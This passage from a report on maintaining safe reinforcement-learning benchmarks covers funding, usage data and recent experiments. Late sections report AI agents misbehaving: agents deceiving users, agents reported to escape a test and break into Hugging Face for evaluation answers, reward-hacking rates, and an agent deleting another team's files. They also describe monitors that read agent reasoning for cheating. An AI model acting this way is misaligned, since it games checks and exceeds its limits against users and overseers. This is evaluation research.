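| Sovereign Tech Fund | Paying for work on FreeBSD and other projects | Little other software depends on the suite, and the job may be too small |
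| EU Sovereign Tech Fund | Pilot in design | Probably the same as for the German fund |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | Accepts applications all year | The suite's main problem is compatibility, not security |

A US university could take over the suite and apply to NSF, but it would have to propose an organisation to manage the software, even though the immediate need is a few weeks of programming.

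### Grants from AI safety funders

Funders that specialise in AI safety have fewer of these restrictions. Some have paid for the upkeep of existing tools, though the known grants are small and none is for the environments discussed here. The LTFF supported Pihlakas, but mainly for new benchmarks based on the gridworlds.

Several examples come from Manifund, a website that gives "regrantors" a budget to distribute as they choose. One regrantor is Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Manifund lists three of Nanda's donations to existing tools:

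- $19,703 for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for language models
- $13,000 in "bridge funding" for TransformerLens, a library for examining language models
- $6,800 for SAELens, another library of this type, and related projects

Together they make up about 7 percent of the $587,394 that Nanda had given through the site. The low share doesn't prove neglect, because research salaries cost more than repairs. One researcher received $55,000 for four to six months' work on improving sparse autoencoders, the technique that SAELens is for. Nanda created TransformerLens, so here too the upkeep money came from someone closely connected to the software.

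Inspect Evals has the best-documented need for maintenance. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire introduced it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that built it with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Outsiders contribute tests, and a central team checks and maintains them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), written eight months after the release, reports more than 70 tests, and there were more than 90 by September 2025.

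The maintainers' request for donations on Manifund, *Inspect Evals*, argues that researchers would otherwise have to run "unmaintained research code from individual repos". Safety Gym's users have the same problem. A central team can fix a common fault once for all 90 tests, much as Farama's volunteers do for their environments. The project had a government institute behind it, but its maintainers were still seeking donations within a year of its release.

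Support for individual programmers can be even less secure. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a developer who had spent a month adding features to Inspect, the institute's testing framework, asked for another $10,000 to cover the next month until longer-term funding came through. Meridian Labs based parts of two of its packages on the developer's code. The code is a small example of a public good, since donors paid for the work and another organisation could build on it without paying them.

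The same developer also wrote documentation and investigated bugs. Those jobs are maintenance, but most of the others on the list are new features, and one grant paid for both. Sorting grants into "new" and "upkeep" therefore involves some guesswork.

Grants for starting a project are easier to find than grants for upkeep. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists two from 2023 among the programme's successes: $2,500 for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what parts of a model respond to, and $25,000 for Joseph Bloom, who went on to release SAELens. Funders have good reason to publicise such grants, since a new tool is a more visible result than an existing tool that keeps working.

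Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, made most of its early grants under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for research, open-source teaching materials and a mentoring scheme. A group with such a grant may well maintain some software, but the money is for research and teaching.

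### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF is closing. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers wanted to do other work and that several larger grant programmes had appeared since the fund began in 2017. Up to three-quarters of its remaining money will go mainly to projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding scheme, and the rest to a replacement called the Transformative AI Fund.

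The replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, describes grants for individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. The usual grant of $10,000 to $150,000 would suit a repair well. An individual might present an update to Safety-Gymnasium as a new project, but a group that only wanted to keep maintaining it would have a weaker case.

Lightcone Commons looks more promising. It accepts individuals, companies and organisations outside the US, and expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This reduces free riding among funders, who might otherwise wait for one another to pay, but not among users. It also helps only if an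 evaluator ranks maintenance highly.

The field is not short of money overall. Coefficient Giving recently made a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety, to an organisation formed partly from a 2023 Manifund grantee. EA Funds expects much more money to arrive and worries that there are too few organisations to use it. A shortage of funds therefore seems a poor explanation for the state of the environments. More likely, nobody applied for funding, or funders thought other work mattered more.

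### How complete the grant records are

These examples show that AI safety funders sometimes pay for upkeep, but not how often. Manifund publishes all its regrants. The LTFF's public record is incomplete because some recipients asked it not to report their grants publicly. In the period covered by EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the fund paid 327 grants, and 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, made this request. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on what it supports and why.

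Even a complete list of awards would miss some upkeep. Searching it for "maintenance" would not find a research grant that pays a student to fix a library one day a week. The UK AI Security Institute can support software through its own employees as well as through grants, and staff time wouldn't be listed. A proper count would have to cover Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a major AI safety funder) and the institute, and would require asking grantees how they spent the money.

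Information about failed applications would also be useful. If funders have turned down many requests to maintain environments, more money or different rules might help. If they have received no such requests, they would do better to look for maintainers and invite them to apply.

### Who should pay

The lab that releases an environment is the obvious candidate to pay for its upkeep. Its engineers know the code, it chose the dependencies that later caused trouble, and it gains some reputation from the release. A few weeks of an engineer's time each year would make little difference to a company the size of OpenAI or Google.

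Requiring labs to maintain the code they release would make releasing it more work. Suppose a release brings a lab reputation and outside contributions worth 60 days of work and takes 30 days to prepare, for a net gain of 30 days. If the lab must also spend 40 days a year on upkeep for five years, it has a net loss of 170 days and may decide to publish only the paper. Outsiders would then have no code to fork or repair, which is worse than having code that is hard to install.

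This objection is more serious for some environments than for others. The gridworlds have few dependencies and might need only two days of upkeep a year, which would leave the lab in the example 20 days ahead. The duty would mainly discourage the release of complicated suites such as Safety Gym, which are also the hardest for outsiders to rebuild from a paper. It would also be hard to enforce, as NeurIPS's unchecked maintenance plans suggest. A lab that keeps control of a safety benchmark can also change a test on which its own algorithms compete.

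Users could pay instead, since they get the benefit and know what is broken. Roboti financed MuJoCo this way. But a fee excludes some people, which harms research and saves the maintainer almost nothing. Voluntary contributions avoid this but allow free riding. One partial remedy is a conditional pledge, in which 20 groups each promise two days' work and owe nothing unless all 20 sign up. No group then risks working on an effort that fails for lack of support, though each may still hold back in the hope that others will fill the places.

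Charitable funders don't need to recover their money, so they can pay for work that helps everyone a little. The main argument against their paying for upkeep is that the same money could go toward testing current AI systems, which a funder may reasonably prefer to maintaining a 2019 robot benchmark. Also, if charities regularly rescue code that wealthy companies abandon, the companies have less reason to look after it.

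The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, wants governments to do more. Responding to a European Union policy package, it warned of "degraded security or orphaned software" if nobody pays for maintenance. Taxes are the usual answer to free riding, because everyone has to contribute. But the case for tax funding is much stronger for Log4j, which ran inside thousands of companies' systems, than for an environment used by a few research groups. Taxpayers in one country would also be paying for a benefit that goes mostly to researchers elsewhere. Germany accepts this for basic software, while NSF limits its grants to US organisations.

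### End dates, handovers and one-off grants

Some arrangements would commit the releasing lab to less than open-ended upkeep. The cheapest is to announce an end date at release, for example by promising repairs for two years. The lab would know its maximum cost in advance, and users would know when to look for an alternative. The environment would still break eventually, so the promise would be worth more if the lab finished by saving a working container and a set of reference recordings for whoever came next.

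A handover can keep the original project alive, as it did for Gym. The lab has to do little more than choose a new maintainer and transfer control. But someone must be willing to take over, and handing over control creates a security risk because the new maintainer can change code that other people install automatically. NSF lists insider threats among the dangers its security awards should address. A lab can reduce the risk by giving control to an established group or by requiring two people to approve each release.

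For Safety-Gymnasium, a one-off grant seems the most practical choice, because the work has a clear end, a comparison of scores before and after the update. A funder could copy the Sovereign Tech Fund and pay in stages, with the last payment due only after the comparison. Otherwise the grantee might stop as soon as the suite could be installed. If the job took 40 days, it would cost about $14,000 at the LTFF's rate, plus computing time for the comparison. AI agents could do much of the programming for less.

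The releasing lab could also provide the money. A fixed payment to a successor would deter releases less than years of compulsory support would, and it would give the work to people who still use the software. But dependencies will keep changing after the grant ends. A repair made in 2026 may need repeating by 2029, and a funder would then have to decide whether enough people still used the suite to justify another grant.

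## Usage data: whether the classic environments still serve safety research

Researchers still train agents on Safety Gym's tasks, but nearly always through the Peking University successor. Fewer people use the AI Safety Gridworlds, though their users now include people who test language models. Anyone deciding whether to pay for another round of repairs would want to know how many people use these environments, but users are hard to count.

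### Papers that run the code

Fifteen papers from September 2025 to November 2026 illustrate current use of these suites. They are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of safe RL research depends on them.

| What the researchers ran | Papers |
|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, clearly identified | 7 |
| Probably Safety-Gymnasium, but with a name, description or citation that belongs to Safety Gym | 3 |
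| A simplified task derived from Safety-Gymnasium | 1 |
| "Safety Gym" tasks, with no clear sign of whose code | 1 |
| A Safety Gym task rebuilt for graphics processors | 1 |
| AI Safety Gridworlds, with language models | 2 |

None of the fifteen clearly used OpenAI's original code. Users of the successor typically run a handful of its tasks to test a new algorithm. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used eight and *ProSh* (2025) used six.

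The suite named in a paper is not always the one used. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, then describes them as OpenAI's Safety Gym. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the name Safety Gym but cites the Peking University paper on Safety-Gymnasium. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the name Safety-Gymnasium but cites the 2019 Safety Gym paper. Counting citations would therefore attribute some of each suite's users to the other.

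A citation count would include papers that only mention a suite. For example, Tomilin and colleagues cite both Safety Gym and the gridworlds in a comparison of benchmarks but report no experiments on either. They did run Safety-Gymnasium to compare it with CRAX, and they call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used safe RL benchmark for continuous control (tasks in which the agent sets motor forces instead of choosing from a list of moves).

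Download counts are also hard to interpret. The package by Ji and colleagues was downloaded from PyPI 718 times in one month around August 2025, and about 2,700 times a month in 2026. The increase could come from new users or from one laboratory's automated tests. Only two other packages depended on it in 2025, so most downloads were probably by people who wanted the tasks themselves. Users of the two original suites copy the code from GitHub, which shows download traffic only to people who help run a repository.

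A better method, which nobody appears to have tried, would be to search the code published with each paper for the line that loads the environment, since `safety_gym` and `safety_gymnasium` are different names in Python.

### A recent experiment and its results

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tries to fix a common fault in Lagrangian methods. The penalty for unsafe behaviour rises while an agent exceeds the cost limit and falls once the agent is within it. The reward then dominates again, and the agent drifts back over the limit.

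Their method looks for a slightly safer version of each action during training. It generates 15 or 63 small random changes to the action, depending on the task, and picks the change Δa (possibly none) that minimises

w‖Δa‖ + max(0, Q(s, a + Δa) − d)

Here, s is the robot's situation, a is its intended action, Q is the predicted future cost, d is the cost limit, and w is a weight that favours small changes. Training then moves the agent towards the safer action.

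Liu and colleagues added this to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested them on five speed-limit tasks and three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They trained each agent five times and ran 100 test episodes after each training run. The table compares their versions with SAC-Lag, which uses an ordinary adjustable penalty, and CVPO, a method from 2022.

| Method | Tasks with average cost within the limit of 25 | PointGoal1: reward, cost | CarGoal1: reward, cost |
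|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 4 of 8 | 20.6, 21.3 | 34.8, 25.9 |
| CVPO | 7 of 8 | 26.8, 24.9 | 34.3, 23.5 |
| SAC-SGPC | 8 of 8 | 25.6, 12.6 | 31.8, 13.0 |
| TD3-SGPC | 8 of 8 | 23.3, 9.6 | 29.5, 14.4 |

The new method, SAC-SGPC, clearly reduced constraint violations, but the goal in a constrained problem is to get the most reward within the limit. By that standard, CVPO did slightly better on both Goal tasks, though the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. SAC-SGPC did better on the speed-limit tasks. With the Ant robot, its reward was 2,886 and CVPO's was 1,659, both within the limit.

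Comparing results from different papers is harder because researchers change the tasks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) made each simulated time step 2.5 times as long to speed up learning, as two earlier papers had done. A robot that took 50 steps to cross a hazard zone would take 20 at the same speed, so its cost for the crossing would fall from 50 to 20. It would also have 2.5 times as much simulated time to reach goals.

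Cost limits vary too. Liu and colleagues used 25, with extra tests at 15 and 5, while *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 40. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a limit of 20 on every task made rewards on Push and Button fall to near zero for every method, so those tasks were no longer useful for comparing methods. PPO with an adjustable penalty, for example, earned 23.5 on Goal but 2.6 on Button. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, with a limit of 25, every SAC and TD3 agent earned at least 29 on PointButton1. The limit probably doesn't explain all of that gap, since the algorithms differed and the robots may have too.

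A maintainer could help with this by publishing a few standard configurations, each with its own name, time step and cost limit.

### Why the environments may still deserve upkeep

Robots still need to learn within safety limits, and some research on this has moved beyond simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in simulators and then ran them on two real robots without further training. This is difficult because a robot that obeys a safety limit in simulation can break it in reality if the simulator's physics are slightly wrong.

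SPiDR trains the agent in many copies of the simulator, each with slightly different physical properties. At every step it asks several copies to predict what will happen next, and adds their disagreement to the cost:

training cost = c + λv

Here c is the ordinary cost, v measures how much the predictions vary, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. In one example with a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped. As and colleagues report that the agents met their safety limits on both real robots. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the real robot is similar enough to the simulated ones.

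They also used Safety Gym tasks in their simulated tests, including a version of PointGoal2 for MJX. This may be the mjx-safety-gym package, which seems to come from ETH Zurich, where As works. If so, the old benchmark contributed to research on real machines through a rewritten version.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tested safety filters, which leave the ordinary agent in charge until its predicted safety falls below a threshold, then hand control to a more cautious agent. In 25 runs per method on Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal, a filter with an adaptive threshold led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, and both led to fewer than no filter.

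There is also some interest outside robotics. One of the three researchers behind SGPC works for China Southern Power Grid's control centre, though the experiments used only simulated robots.

Small environments also let researchers repeat tests with little computing power and sometimes work out the right answer exactly. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) used its own five-by-five grid and a CarGoal task reduced to a finite set of situations and choices. It trained each method with 100 random seeds, 20 times as many as Liu and colleagues used on the full tasks. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route in DeepMind's box-pushing grid earns 45 points of reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while the safe detour earns 43 on both. Researchers can therefore tell whether an agent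 took the safe route without a human judge.

This is a stronger argument for keeping the gridworlds than for keeping Safety Gym, because nobody can solve Safety Gym's physics on paper. But a researcher can write a five-by-five grid in an afternoon, so the main reason to preserve DeepMind's gridworlds is to compare new results with old ones.

### How Safe RLHF applied cost limits to language models

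*Safe RLHF*, published in 2023 by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, also brought constrained RL to language models. Until then, developers had often trained chatbots with a single score for how much people liked an answer, which combined helpfulness and harmlessness. These goals can conflict, since an assistant can avoid harm by refusing every request but would then be useless.

The researchers therefore asked people two separate questions about each pair of answers: which was more helpful, and which was more harmful. From these judgements they trained a reward model R and a cost model C, and set the language model the problem

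maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a user's request, y the model's answer and d the limit. During training, the model's score for an answer was roughly R − λC. The weight λ rose when average harm exceeded the limit and fell when it didn't, as the fine does in OpenAI's self-driving example.

They applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from about 53 percent to 2.5 percent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The adjustable weight worked better than the fixed weights they tried.

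Like Safety Gym's cost limit, the method restricts only an average, so a model could meet the limit with thousands of harmless answers and a few dangerous ones. This weakness matters more for a chatbot than for a simulated robot, because people deliberately search for requests that produce dangerous answers.

The group has since moved on to newer projects, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits to Safe RLHF's main code in the year to April 2026. Xuehai Pan had made 88 of the project's 111 commits, so it depended on a single contributor even more than Safety-Gymnasium did.

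Researchers have also brought the idea back to robots. The 2026 paper on preference-based constraint inference uses Safety-Gymnasium to test a method that learns safety costs from preferences instead of taking them from the environment. OpenAI asked for this kind of work when it released Safety Gym.

Safe RLHF is good evidence that the theory of constrained decision problems was useful, but weaker evidence for maintaining the code. The theory is older than Safety Gym, and using it to train a chatbot doesn't require a working robot simulator.

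### Why the effort might be better spent elsewhere

Some people doubted early on that Safety Gym could show much about safety. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat in about 2021 that the project seemed like "maybe wishful thinking". Cook argued that an agent can obey all its rules and still behave dangerously. For example, a self-driving car with a rule against collisions could drive two centimetres from other cars all day.

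A good score on Safety Gym means only that an algorithm can satisfy the constraints it is given. Someone else still has to choose the right constraints, but the ability to satisfy them is useful even if it solves only half of the problem.

In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said there was no active development because there had not been "a sufficient need". The repository's notices don't include a reason. The company may have meant a need for new features, but repairs were certainly needed, because users had been reporting installation failures since the month after the release.

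The more serious objection is that the most worrying failures, as of 2026, come from language-model agents that use computers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

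Current tests resemble that kind of work much more closely. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing what the user wanted. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using.

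| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A robot's route around a hazard zone is very weak evidence of which of these models would delete a colleague's files. The gridworlds are more relevant, since a boat that shuttles over one reward tile is also gaming its score. But a model could recognise the trick in a simple grid and miss it in a long programming task, or the reverse.

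Researchers could test whether models rank the same way on gridworlds and text scenarios by running about 20 models on both. The 1-bit danger signals paper has some of the materials, because it pairs its five gridworlds with five text scenarios, such as a database migration, that pose the same safety problems. If the rankings matched, the gridworlds, which are cheap to run, would be a useful early check.

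DeepMind's hidden score is exact, a feature of the old suites that newer tests have had to recreate because it is often unclear whether an agent has cheated on a realistic task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its cheating figures as minimums because that monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds known loopholes into programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The bucket in DeepMind's tomato garden was much the same kind of planted loophole, but programming is a setting where people actually use agents.

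Updating Safety-Gymnasium would take little effort away from testing chatbots, because the people who could do it are mostly robotics and RL researchers, who would not otherwise spend those few weeks of work on chatbots. The tradeoff is greater for a funder with one budget for both kinds of test.

### Whether newer suites repeat the pattern

Suites for language models have many of the same weaknesses, and they can also compete with their developer's own products. OpenAI published Evals, a framework with a public collection of tests, in March 2023. It later added a similar tool to its developer platform, which gave the company less reason to develop the public version.

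These suites often depend on particular models, which is a new weakness. Many tests use a language model to grade the answers, and the company that runs the grader can change or retire it. For example, OpenAI shut down several GPT-3 models in January 2024. A test that relied on one of them would need a new grader, and its scores might then shift even if nothing else in the test changed. A lock file or container can't preserve a model that runs only on its provider's servers.

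METR's tools have a more encouraging history. METR built its own platform, Vivaria, for running agents on tasks, then decided to move to Inspect, the UK institute's framework. The move is bad for Vivaria's remaining users, but it gives two organisations a reason to maintain the same framework. Safe RL researchers, by contrast, produced at least seven suites.

Inspect Evals, the collection of tests built on that framework, has the best arrangements of the three, but even its central team has had to ask for donations.

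Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test questions private so that AI developers can't train on them. This makes the results more trustworthy, but if the company loses interest or closes, outsiders will have nothing to fork. The Peking University group could rebuild Safety Gym only because OpenAI had published the code. Efroni released all the environments, so other people can maintain them, but future models may learn the loopholes.

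As a compromise, a company could publish the code that runs a test, keep the questions private and name another organisation to receive them if it stops maintaining the test.

### Broken, solved and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark can also lose its value while it still runs perfectly, and then maintenance won't help.

| Condition | What users see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | The code fails to install or run | Repair it |
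| Solved, or "saturated" | The best systems all score near the maximum | Write harder tasks |
| Contaminated | Systems saw the problems or answers in training | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| Faulty scoring | Correct work fails the test | Correct the scoring and change the version number |

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had at least two of these conditions by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Updating the benchmark's dependencies would not have fixed either fault.

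Safety Gym is in the first row of the table. Its successor still runs, but some of the successor's easier tasks may be close to solved, at least as tests of staying within a cost limit of 25. Both versions of SGPC stayed within that limit on all eight tasks, and CVPO exceeded it on only one, with a cost of 25.1. However, these were the easier versions of the navigation tasks, and the experiments left out Doggo, the hardest of the original robots.

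Harder tasks still separate the methods. On the upper two of CRAX's three difficulty levels, PPO with an adjustable penalty stayed within the safety limit on every task but never earned the highest reward of the safe methods. Learning from camera images was much harder, and on five of the eight tasks none of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tried learned anything useful from them, even when the methods ignored safety.

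Contamination is less of a concern for robots than for language models, because a robot agent starts with no knowledge and the layout changes every episode. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested on the gridworlds, for example, may have had the safe solution to each grid in their training data. Changing the maps would be an easy precaution, and Pihlakas's fork can already generate random ones.
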